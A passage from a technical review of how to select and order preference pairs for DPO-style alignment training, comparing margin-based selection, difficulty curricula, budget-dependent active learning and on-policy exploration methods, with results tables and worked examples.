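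Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reached the opposite conclusion with finished datasets. They calculated two signed margins for each labelled pair, one from a reward model and one from the implicit rewards of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on the 2,000 pairs with the most positive, nearest-zero or most negative margins. The table gives win rates in per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

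| Pairs chosen by | Reddit summaries | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward model, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit reward, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit reward, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit reward, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |

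Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. Pairs with the most positive margins did better than random pairs in four of the six, and pairs with the most negative margins always did worst.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to label noise, which flips more labels on close pairs than on pairs with a large quality gap. Training on many wrong labels pulls the estimated reward differences towards zero, and choosing pairs with large positive margins counteracts this. The two kinds of margin were only weakly correlated, so the team also combined them, ranking pairs highest when both margins strongly supported the label. The combination did best on Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, and nearly as well as the best single margin on Anthropic HH.

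The most positive and most negative pairs can't be told apart before labelling, so a developer who selected large margins from an unlabelled pool would get both kinds. The large gains in the table therefore do not transfer directly to buying labels. The most negative pairs also differ somewhat from the confident mistakes that the certainty rule is meant to find. In a finished dataset, many of them are probably mislabelled, and a reliable judge would have chosen the other response.

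Both teams report on an implicit margin, but they compute it from different models. Yang and colleagues use the policy they are about to train further, so a large margin often means the policy has already learned that preference. Deng and colleagues use a separate model and start the policy afresh, with all its own margins at zero. Their implicit margin is therefore an estimate of the quality gap that doesn't come from the policy being trained, much like a reward model's gap.

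| Work | What it measures | Available before labelling? | Source of responses | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Trained policy's own margin | Yes | Current policy | Small margins |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Ensemble's predicted gap | Yes | Thirty other models | Large gaps |
| Geng and colleagues | Average gap between two models | Roughly, from model size | Two other models | Gaps of about 0.55 or more |
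| Xiao and colleagues | Judge's measured gap | No | Policy before training | Large gaps, but not the largest |
| Deng and colleagues | Signed margins from outside models | No | Mainly finished datasets | Large positive margins |

Separating the policy's own margin from the quality gap resolves much of the conflict. The results are compatible if the most useful pairs have a large quality gap but the policy's margin does not yet favor the better response. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a score based on this idea, called alignment potential, which measures how far the policy's implicit margin falls short of the gap given by an outside reward. If the outside gap is 3.0, a pair scores low when the policy's margin is already 2.9 and high when it is 0.2.

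Label noise may explain some of what remains. PairRM labelled Yang and colleagues' pairs and was also one of their two evaluators, so even its narrow preferences were consistent with that evaluation. People label close pairs less consistently, which would make small margins less useful. But noise cannot be the only reason small gaps do badly, because Xiao and colleagues also took their labels from a single reward model and still found that small gaps produced poor policies.

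## Curricula: ordering by difficulty and changing the rule with the budget

A developer whose dataset contains pairs with both wide and narrow quality gaps can keep all the pairs and choose only their order. The policy trains first on the pairs with wide gaps and later on those with narrow gaps. Several teams report that this kind of curriculum works better than training in random order. Because every pair already has a label, a curriculum can save labels only indirectly, as a better loss function would, by producing an equally good policy from fewer pairs.

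A schedule can also change the acquisition function as labels accumulate, for example by selecting typical prompts first and uncertain ones later. This can reduce the number of labels needed, because it determines which ones the developer buys. The evidence comes mainly from image classification, while most curriculum experiments on preference data only reorder pairs that already have labels.

### What makes a pair difficult

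An order can guide labelling only if the developer can calculate difficulty before asking the judge. Two common measures don't allow this:

| Measure | A pair is difficult if | Available before labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | the judge gives both responses similar scores | No |
| Validation loss | a policy trained on other pairs ranks the responses wrongly | No |
| Log-probability gap | the reference model finds both responses about equally likely | Yes, apart from its sign |
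| Prompt complexity | sampled responses to the prompt vary widely in perplexity | Yes |

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They recorded the training step after which a policy's implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4 in favour of the preferred response. Across ten runs of each of four models, with different training data and random seeds, the policies learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. Testing the policy after every update takes a lot of compute, so for larger datasets the team used validation loss. They split the data in half, trained a policy with DPO on each half, and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. The correlation between the average loss and the learning step was above 0.92 for all four models.

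The DPO loss on a pair falls as its signed implicit margin rises, so ranking pairs by validation loss is almost the same as ranking them by the signed margin that Deng and colleagues took from a separate small model. Both rankings depend on the preference label, so a pair on which the policy is confident may be among the easiest in the dataset if the label agrees with the policy, or among the hardest if it disagrees.

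*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt's complexity as the standard deviation of the perplexities of ten sampled responses, calculated under a fixed outside model. (Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's tokens are, on average, under a model.) Complexity had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of prompt difficulty and 0.31 with prompt length. It differs from predictive entropy, since a high-entropy prompt has zero complexity if all ten responses have the same perplexity.

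### Three pairs from four responses

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, introduced the best-known curriculum for DPO, usually called Curry-DPO. It starts from prompts with four scored responses, which we can call R1 (best) to R4 (worst), and trains in three stages:

1. Train on R1 against R4, the pair with the largest gap.
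2. Make the resulting policy the new reference model and train on R1 against R3.
3. Update the reference model again and train on R1 against R2.

GPT-4 assigned the scores in UltraFeedback, and people assigned them in OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset. Another version sets the order using the reference model's log-probabilities. With Zephyr-7B, the method scored 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model. On other test sets, its win rates were up to 7.5 points higher than standard DPO's.

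Curry-DPO differed from standard DPO in more than the order, since it used three pairs per prompt instead of one. Updating the reference model also changes the loss. Once the trained policy becomes the reference, every margin returns to zero, so pairs the policy had already learned regain a weight of 0.50 in the update. The penalty then limits drift from the new reference, so the policy can end up further from the original model. Pattnaik and colleagues report that the extra pairs, the order and the reference updates each contribute to the gains.

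Curry-DPO also sorts pairs only within each prompt. If the responses to one prompt score 9, 8.5, 8 and 7.5, the easiest pair has a gap of 1.5. If the responses to another score 9, 5, 3 and 1, even the hardest pair has a gap of 4, but the method still trains on it last. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps the staged reference updates but ranks all pairs on a single difficulty scale. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) takes a similar approach to image generation. It ranks images with a reward model and trains on widely separated pairs before close ones.

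### Difficult prompts and close responses

Li and colleagues sort preference pairs by both prompt complexity and the gap between the two responses' ratings. These measures are nearly uncorrelated on UltraFeedback, so even a simple prompt can have two closely rated responses. The team divides each measure into three levels and trains on the resulting nine groups in turn. The best fixed schedule on UltraFeedback orders the groups by the sum of their two difficulty ranks, from lowest to highest. A self-paced version chooses the next group by how much the policy's validation loss on that group has been falling.

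They also assigned pairs to the nine stages at random, to separate the effect of order from the effect of training in stages. This control kept everything else the same, including a rule that replaces the reference model when the policy drifts too far from it. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, averaged over five seeds. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of challenging user questions, are win rates in per cent.

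| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Ordered by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| Ordered by rating gap | 8.28 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| Ordered by both, best fixed schedule | 8.48 | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| Ordered by both, self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8 | 35.6 |

This is the best evidence that order matters for preference pairs. The best fixed schedule beat random stages by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 7.3 on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations across seeds of about one point or less. In blind comparisons, people preferred this schedule's responses 58% of the time and standard DPO's 27% of the time. The self-paced version's further gain is within the noise. Results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenAssistant followed the same pattern.

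The third row is the most relevant to buying labels, because prompt complexity is the only measure here that doesn't need the judge. Ordering by complexity alone gave about the same results as standard DPO on both datasets. Combining it with the rating gap improved results, but the rating gap requires the judge to score both responses. Calculating complexity also requires generating ten responses per prompt, or about 640,000 for UltraFeedback.

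The curriculum did appear to save labels indirectly. With half the data, it scored 8.25 on MT-Bench, slightly higher than standard DPO with all the data. But this comparison only counts the number of pairs. Sorting them by rating gap requires a numerical score for each response, which may take more work than choosing the better one.

Li and colleagues explain these gains by noise in the gradients, but part of their explanation is wrong. They argue that when two responses are close in quality, the margin stays near zero, so the weight of the update varies widely between 0 and 1. But a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.50, and for margins between −0.2 and 0.2, the weight stays between 0.45 and 0.55. They also suggest that random stages did worse than standard DPO because the data changed abruptly between stages, but random groups of about 7,000 pairs should be nearly identical in composition.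 The reference updates may be a likelier cause. If so, the staged setup slightly hurts performance, and a good order more than makes up for it.

### Dropping the difficult pairs

If difficult pairs harm the policy, leaving them out may be better than postponing them. Gao and colleagues compared three ways of using the same data: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easier half or so in random order. Across four models and two datasets, performance fell when training reached the pairs with the highest validation loss. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the team attributes the benefit mainly to excluding difficult pairs rather than to the order.

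Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. Estimating difficulty requires training six additional policies on half the data each, equivalent to three extra passes through the whole dataset. They report large gains over standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but a later comparison in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. The table shows win rates in per cent, with and without AlpacaEval's correction for response length.

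| Model | Tested by | DPO, corrected | Selective DPO, corrected | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 18.2 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the absolute levels are not comparable, but the differences within each row should be. In their test, Selective DPO was slightly worse than standard DPO on both models after the length correction. In a second table, its raw Mistral result was also below standard DPO's, at 3.7. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer responses, which would explain why the raw win rate on Llama rose and the corrected one did not, but not why their own corrected win rates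 rose by 7 to 12 points.

Dropping pairs also removes training on the skills they exercise. Selective DPO scored below standard DPO on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K with all four models. The drop was largest for Mistral, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Some of the lost marks were for correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also note that mathematical examples tend to be among the difficult ones. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. The curriculum that Li and colleagues tested, which saves difficult pairs for the end, made its largest MT-Bench gain in mathematics.

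Some of the difficult pairs are probably mislabelled, since a high validation loss means that the label conflicts with what policies trained on other data predict. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. That rules out nearly all of these labels being wrong, but many could still have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. In a more informative second test, they used a reward model to identify which labels to reverse. This improved on standard DPO by less than a point after the length correction, compared with 7 to 12 points for Selective DPO.

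They argue instead that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Difficulty estimates from a 3-billion-parameter model were also somewhat less useful for training a 7-billion-parameter model than the larger model's own estimates. A pair that isn't worth labeling for one model may therefore be worth labeling for a larger one.

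### Keeping the difficult pairs but changing the loss

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from difficult pairs to the DPO loss. The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response from −60 to −65 and that of the rejected response from −62 to −75. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises by 0.1 × (−5 + 13) = 0.8 and the loss falls, although the policy is now less likely to write either response. Likelihood displacement is a particular risk when the two responses are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected one tends to lower that of the preferred one too.

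MixDPO sorts UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings and applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5. On the remaining 7,387 pairs, it uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the preferred response more likely and ignores the rejected one. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. With Mistral-7B, the length-corrected rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7%, and the Arena-Hard rate hardly changed.

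Pang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. They report that, with DPO used throughout, training on pairs sorted by difficulty gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 than training on them in random order. They also report that fine-tuning on the difficult pairs gave a higher length-corrected win rate than dropping them.

But the gains are fragile. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the length-corrected win rate to 6.5%, below standard DPO, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the rate to 3.8%, about where the model had started. In another test, the team swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and fine-tuning used the next hardest. The corrected win rate fell to 8.7%, which erased the whole gain over standard DPO on that measure, though the team presents the result as evidence of robustness to errors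 in the ratings. Measuring difficulty by a reward model's gap or by the distance between embeddings also did worse than standard DPO after the length correction, but the team trained those versions with a tenth of the learning rate.

### Order, filtering or loss

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they use different definitions of difficulty. Li and colleagues call a pair difficult when its prompt is complex and its two responses are similar in quality. Gao and colleagues use the term for pairs that other policies rank wrongly, and the responses in those pairs may differ widely in quality. A policy might well benefit from training on close pairs late in the process but be harmed by pairs whose labels contradict what it has learned elsewhere.

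Order can also act as mild filtering. Li and colleagues increase the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then gradually reduce it towards zero. If one such schedule covers the whole run, the average learning rate in the last third of the steps is about an eighth of that in the first third. An easy-to-hard order therefore gives difficult pairs much smaller updates, while random order spreads the small updates over all kinds of pairs. The random-stage control doesn't rule this out. A run with a constant learning rate or a hard-to-easy order would, but the results include neither.

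Together, the three studies support at most the claim that difficult pairs should have less influence on the policy through the DPO loss. A developer can drop these pairs, train on them late at a low learning rate, or give them a different loss. It is still unclear whether an easy-to-hard order helps on its own, with the weight of every pair held constant.

### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

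A schedule for buying labels has to work before the labels are known. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that the best selection rule depends on how many labels the developer can afford. A classifier trained on few labels learns most from typical examples, which resemble many others in the pool, while one trained on many labels learns more from unusual or uncertain examples.

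Part of the reason is that an uncertainty score needs a reasonably good model behind it. After a handful of labels, a model's uncertainty says little about what it needs to learn, and under DPO every pair starts with a margin of zero. But typical examples would have an advantage early on even if the scores were perfect. Suppose 80% of prompts are of a common kind and 20% of a rare kind. The model starts with a 50% error rate on both, and every ten labels on one kind halve the error there without affecting the other. With $m_1$ labels on common prompts and $m_2$ on rare ones, the total error is

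$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 2^{-m_1/10} + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 2^{-m_2/10}.$$

At first, a label on a common prompt reduces the error four times as much as one on a rare prompt. It is best to put the first 20 labels all on common prompts, which gives an error of 20%, compared with 42.5% if they all go on rare prompts. After that, both kinds of prompt contribute equally to the error, and the best split of further labels is even.

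Random choice puts 80% of its labels on common prompts, whatever the budget. With 100 labels, it ends with an error of 2.7%, while 60 common and 40 rare labels give 1.25%. The best policy gives common prompts more than 80% of the labels when the budget is below about 33 labels, and less than 80% when it is above.

TypiClust, the method Hacohen and colleagues propose for small budgets, divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels. From each cluster without a label, it picks the item with the smallest average distance to its nearest neighbors. With three labels, the natural clusters in the pool of six are A, B and C; D and E; and F, so TypiClust would choose B, F and either D or E.

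It is hard to say where a small budget ends for preference data, because preference pairs have no classes and a developer can't count labels per class as in classification. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does report a similar change over time in its reward-model comparison on Anthropic HH, where a rule that spread its labels over the feature space did well early and uncertainty sampling caught up later.

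Selecting pairs with the largest implicit margins helped Muldrew and colleagues with a few hundred labels, while selecting those with the smallest worked best for Yang and colleagues, whose policy had already trained on 10,000 examples. These results suggest another possible schedule, in which a developer starts with large margins and switches to small ones when the judge begins to agree with most of the policy's confident predictions. Neither team tested such a switch, and their tasks and judges also differed.

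### Weighting coverage by uncertainty

Switching rules requires knowing when to switch. Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Herding*, avoid this by using one objective that changes gradually from coverage to uncertainty. If $L$ is the set of items with labels and $S$ the new batch, the rule maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(x_i)\max_{j \in L \cup S} k_\sigma(x_i,x_j),$$

where $n$ is the size of the pool, $U$ is the model's uncertainty about an item, and $k_\sigma$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical items and fades with distance. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly it fades. The method builds the batch greedily, adding whichever item raises the sum most.

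If $U$ is the same for every item, this is the facility-location objective from coreset selection, and the rule selects only for coverage. If $\sigma$ is very small, a label covers only its own item, so the sum depends only on the uncertainty of the chosen items and the rule becomes ordinary uncertainty sampling.

Two adjustments move the rule between these extremes. Calibrating the model's probabilities makes a poorly trained model's predictions less confident, so early in training all items have similar uncertainty and coverage dominates. The other adjustment is to reduce $\sigma$ as the labelled items become more densely packed. With more labels, differences in uncertainty grow and each label covers a smaller neighborhood, so uncertainty has more influence.

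The pool of six shows the effect of the width. Suppose similarity is $\exp(-d^2/\gamma)$, where $d$ is the distance between prompt positions and the width increases with $\gamma$. We can measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted verdict.

| $\gamma$ | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | D | F |
| 0.5 | B | F | D |
| 0.1 | C | A | B |

At the larger widths, B represents A and C, so the other labels go elsewhere. At the smallest width, the rule treats A, B and C as unrelated and labels all three, as the plain uncertainty rule did. The method would not normally use such a small width with only three labels. If the labelled prompts were B, D and F, the closest two would still be 9 apart.

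Uncertainty Herding seems well suited to the start of DPO training, when all pairs are equally uncertain, because it then selects for coverage without needing a special first round. Applying it to preference pairs would still require a suitable distance between pairs, as coreset selection does, and a measure of uncertainty that doesn't favour ties no label could resolve.

Bae and colleagues report that in classification, the method matches or beats the alternatives at both small and large budgets. Shen and colleagues compare selection rules for preference pairs, as do Melikidze and colleagues, but neither comparison includes this method.

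## How on-policy sampling changes the pool

Uncertainty Herding, like many of the rules in this field, comes from image classification, where the pool stays the same while the model learns. In online preference training, the policy generates the responses in the pool. Each update changes the responses it is likely to give, so the developer has different pairs to choose from in every round.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake. Two independent samples differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so half of all pairs let the judge correct the mistake. That share falls to 18% when the policy is right 90% of the time, and to 2% when it is right 99% of the time. The drop hardly matters in these cases, because the policy has little left to learn about the question. However, the share is also 2% when the policy is wrong 99% of the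 time, and the developer would then have to generate about fifty pairs to find one that contains both answers. An acquisition function can't make up for a missing correct answer, because it can only select from responses the policy has generated.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives the theoretical case for letting the pool change during training. For log-linear policies, if all the responses come from one fixed policy, the error after $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is large if that policy rarely writes what the best policy would write. About $C$ labels are enough to train a policy with better coverage. The next batch comes from that policy, so each of its labels is more informative. The argument does not involve an acquisition function. It implies that random pairs from the current policy should beat random pairs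 from the original one, so a selection rule has a higher baseline to beat.

### What goes out of date

Some of the data that a selection rule stores remains valid after the policy is updated. A frozen model gives a prompt the same embedding throughout training, so a rule that selects prompts for coverage can reuse the distances between them. Response embeddings from a frozen model also stay correct, but they describe text that the policy may no longer generate. Gradient embeddings change even for the same text because they depend on the policy's weights.

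Uncertainty scores also change with every batch of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pair stops being informative once the reward model has learned from other labels which response is likely to win. Ding and colleagues can choose a whole batch from stored predictions only because their responses are fixed and their objective takes those predictions as given.

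Labels also shape the later pool. If early labels train the policy to be brief, it will soon write mostly short responses, and later pairs will provide little information about how the judge weighs a thorough answer against a short one. This makes acquisition functions harder to compare, because after the first round each one chooses from a pool that its own labels helped produce.

These arguments are based on how the rules work. No published experiment seems to have measured how much harm stale scores do by running the same loop with and without refreshing them.

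### When the responses agree

A policy's responses to the same prompt can become very similar. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten responses from an aligned model to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped responses whose wording overlapped enough. On 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. Grouping by sentence embeddings instead raised the figure to 79%, so the measured similarity depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

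Uncertainty measures based on disagreement among samples give all these questions a score of zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong, so they cannot detect errors there better than chance. The entropy of the policy's individual token choices did slightly better, ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu attributes this homogenization to DPO, but the evidence is mixed. The share of single-group questions was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version, so something in the later training matters. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the share rose much less, from 0.0% before any fine-tuning to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Tulu-3, which also went through DPO, reached only 0.5%, so the training recipe evidently makes a large difference.

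Average token entropy fell from 1.18 to 0.78 nats over Zephyr's training stages, so the policy kept about two thirds of its token-level uncertainty even as its answers became more alike. Entropy is a misleading selection signal in this case, where a policy gives one answer in many wordings.

Liu tested these scores for detecting errors, not for choosing labels, so the consequence for active learning is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If every response repeats the same error, the judge can only compare their style. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, helps only a little, since 38% of questions still had a single group at a temperature of 1.5. A developer may have to get the correct answer from elsewhere, for example by collecting responses from other models, as Melikidze and colleagues do.

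### Entropy, coverage, gradients and gaps

Studies have measured the loss of diversity but not its effect on which prompts entropy rules select. If entropy falls faster on factual questions than on open-ended ones, the ranking will shift towards prompts with many acceptable answers. That would worsen a weakness entropy rules already have with a fixed pool.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* directly tested the rule that selects the largest implicit reward margins, by reimplementing Muldrew and colleagues' method in a loop that updates the policy after every batch. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method needed far fewer labels than random selection of on-policy pairs, but with 6.9 billion parameters it did about the same as random selection. When GPT-4o-mini replaced a reward model as the judge, the policy learned quickly at first but then fell behind one trained on random pairs.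 This fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that large margins indicate mistakes mainly early in training.

The effects on coverage rules described here are inferred rather than measured. As the responses to each prompt become more alike, their embeddings move closer together, and most of the remaining distance in the pool lies between prompts. A coverage rule that embeds prompts and responses together then behaves much like one that embeds prompts alone. Chen and colleagues' coreset results cannot confirm this, because all the candidates were drawn once, before preference training began.

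In theory, gradient rules have an advantage on a homogeneous pool because they give low scores to pairs of near-identical responses. But paraphrases of the same answer can still score highly because they use different tokens. Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on new responses each round and found evidence that a gradient rule can work on a changing pool, though they used only 50 labels at a time.

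Quality-gap rules become harder to apply as training makes bad responses rarer. If 30% of a policy's responses are poor, 94% of eight-response samples contain at least one poor response. If training reduces the share to 5%, only 34% do. The developer can then generate more responses, accept narrower gaps or take the rejected response from another model. This too is an inference, based on the arithmetic of sampling, and no experiment tracked the gaps as a policy improved.

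### AMPO: one good response against several bad ones

Active Multi-Preference Optimization, or *AMPO*, draws many responses to each prompt and trains on a small group of them instead of a single pair. A reward model scores every response. The highest-scoring one becomes the positive example $y_+$, and a selection rule picks a set $S^-$ of $k$ negatives. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y_+)}}{e^{s(y_+)} + \sum_{j \in S^-} e^{s(y_j)}}, \qquad s(y_i) = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \alpha\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

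where $r_i$ is a response's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\alpha$ sets how much the rewards count. The loss falls when probability moves from the negatives to the best response. One feature of the formula is odd. The update pushes down each negative in proportion to its share of the sum in the denominator, so with a positive $\alpha$, a terrible response gets a weaker push than a mediocre one of equal probability.

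*AMPO* compares three ways of choosing the negatives:

- BottomK takes the $k$ responses with the lowest rewards.
- Coreset sorts the responses into $k$ clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scoring one from each.
- Opt-Select looks for $k$ responses that lie close to all the others, giving more weight to those with low rewards.

Suppose a prompt has six responses: the best one, three near-identical refusals with rewards of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and two versions of the same wrong answer with rewards of 0.30 and 0.32. To select two negatives, BottomK picks two refusals, while Coreset picks one refusal and one version of the wrong answer.

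Opt-Select chooses the negatives $S^-$ that minimise $\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i} \min_{j \in S^-} d(y_i, y_j)$, where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst response counts at most 2.7 times as much as the best, so distance usually matters more than reward. This choice provably maximises the policy's expected reward, assuming that suppressing one response also limits the probability of its neighbors. But the theorem also allows the policy to put nearly all its probability on the best response, which gives the highest possible reward whichever negatives are chosen.

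The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The table gives win rates in per cent and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| Best against worst, SimPO | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| BottomK | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
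| Coreset | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

On AlpacaEval 2, switching from one pair to a group brought a larger gain than choosing the group for diversity. Coreset beat BottomK by 1.6 points on that benchmark after length correction, and by 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 2 points. The table doesn't include results for repeated training runs. Coreset also beat Opt-Select on every measure, despite the theorem. All the methods tended to do worse at higher sampling temperatures, but Coreset and Opt-Select were less sensitive to temperature.

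These results do not show how well the selection rules work when the pool changes during training. *AMPO* describes a loop in which the policy generates new responses after each update, but the experiment sampled them all from the starting model. The method also doesn't reduce labeling, because the reward model scores all 32 responses before selection begins. Clustering could even do harm if all 32 responses are nearly identical, because the algorithm still divides them into $k$ clusters, and the loss then lowers the probability of near-copies of the response it is meant to promote.

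### Good responses or an accurate reward

When the policy writes the pool, the developer faces an exploration problem: labels can go to responses that already look good or to responses whose quality is unclear. Suppose two equally credible reward models score five responses to one prompt:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 |
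| E | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A rule designed to make the reward as accurate as possible picks D and E. Model 1 gives D an 88% chance of beating E and Model 2 gives it 12%, so the label would provide 0.33 nats of information about which model is right. But both models rate D and E well below A, so the label doesn't directly determine which response the policy should give to this prompt. It could still help with other prompts if the two models disagree about them for the same reason.

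Double Thompson sampling picks A and B because each model ranks a different one of them highest. Comparing them bears directly on which response is best, but the label provides only 0.015 nats of information because both models predict a close contest. A compromise is to pair one model's top-ranked response with the response whose chance of beating it is most uncertain. Starting from Model 1, this rule picks A and C, and the label provides 0.12 nats.

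*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared rules of the first two kinds. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and an ensemble of ten small networks estimated their rewards. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. When it judged the same pair twice, its verdicts matched only 62% of the time on average. The study tested double Thompson sampling and the information-seeking rule infomax against passive sampling, which took two of the 100 responses at random, and Boltzmann exploration, which favoured high predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty.

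Double Thompson sampling did best, needing only about 3,000 labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of responses that were clearly poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules without uncertainty estimates, but still did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

Gemini Nano did not change in this experiment. At test time, the system generated 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward, so it could only get better at choosing among responses from the same distribution.

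*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* applies Thompson sampling to a policy that does change. Its method, SEA, selects responses differently depending on who labels them. If the labels come from users of a live service, SEA uses double Thompson sampling, because users read both responses and both should therefore be good. If the developer pays annotators, a bad response does no harm, so SEA uses the compromise rule that picked A and C above.

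Experiments on Reddit summaries supported the distinction. The judge saw the best responses during training with double Thompson sampling, but the compromise rule produced the best trained policy, followed by pure information-seeking and then double Thompson sampling. The paper suggests that the reward model learns less from two similarly good responses, and that such pairs also give the policy smaller updates.

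With policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed two to five times fewer labels than training on randomly chosen on-policy pairs. It also beat XPO, which adds an exploration term to the DPO loss. Part of the reduction in labels comes from training the policy on extra pairs that the ensemble labels itself, and removing these pairs made the policy worse. Another variant kept the policy fixed and trained only the reward model, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. It stopped improving once the reward model converged, which is direct evidence that an unchanging pool can limit what exploration achieves.

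### Exploration at a larger scale

In the largest of these experiments, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. They compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Random, from 16 responses |
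| Information-directed | Current policy | Largest disagreement in an ensemble of 100 |

The information-directed method did best, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes from both on-policy sampling and pair selection, since the offline method uses neither. Comparing the last two rows would isolate the effect of pair selection.

The paper also projects that one million labels would match a billion offline, a thousandfold saving. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. The fitted curve has the form $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels. The projection is very sensitive to $b$. Halving the share of losses would take 1,024 times as many labels if $b$ were 0.10, but about 320 times as many if it were 0.12. The judge was again a reward model,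 built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so neither figure comes from human labels.

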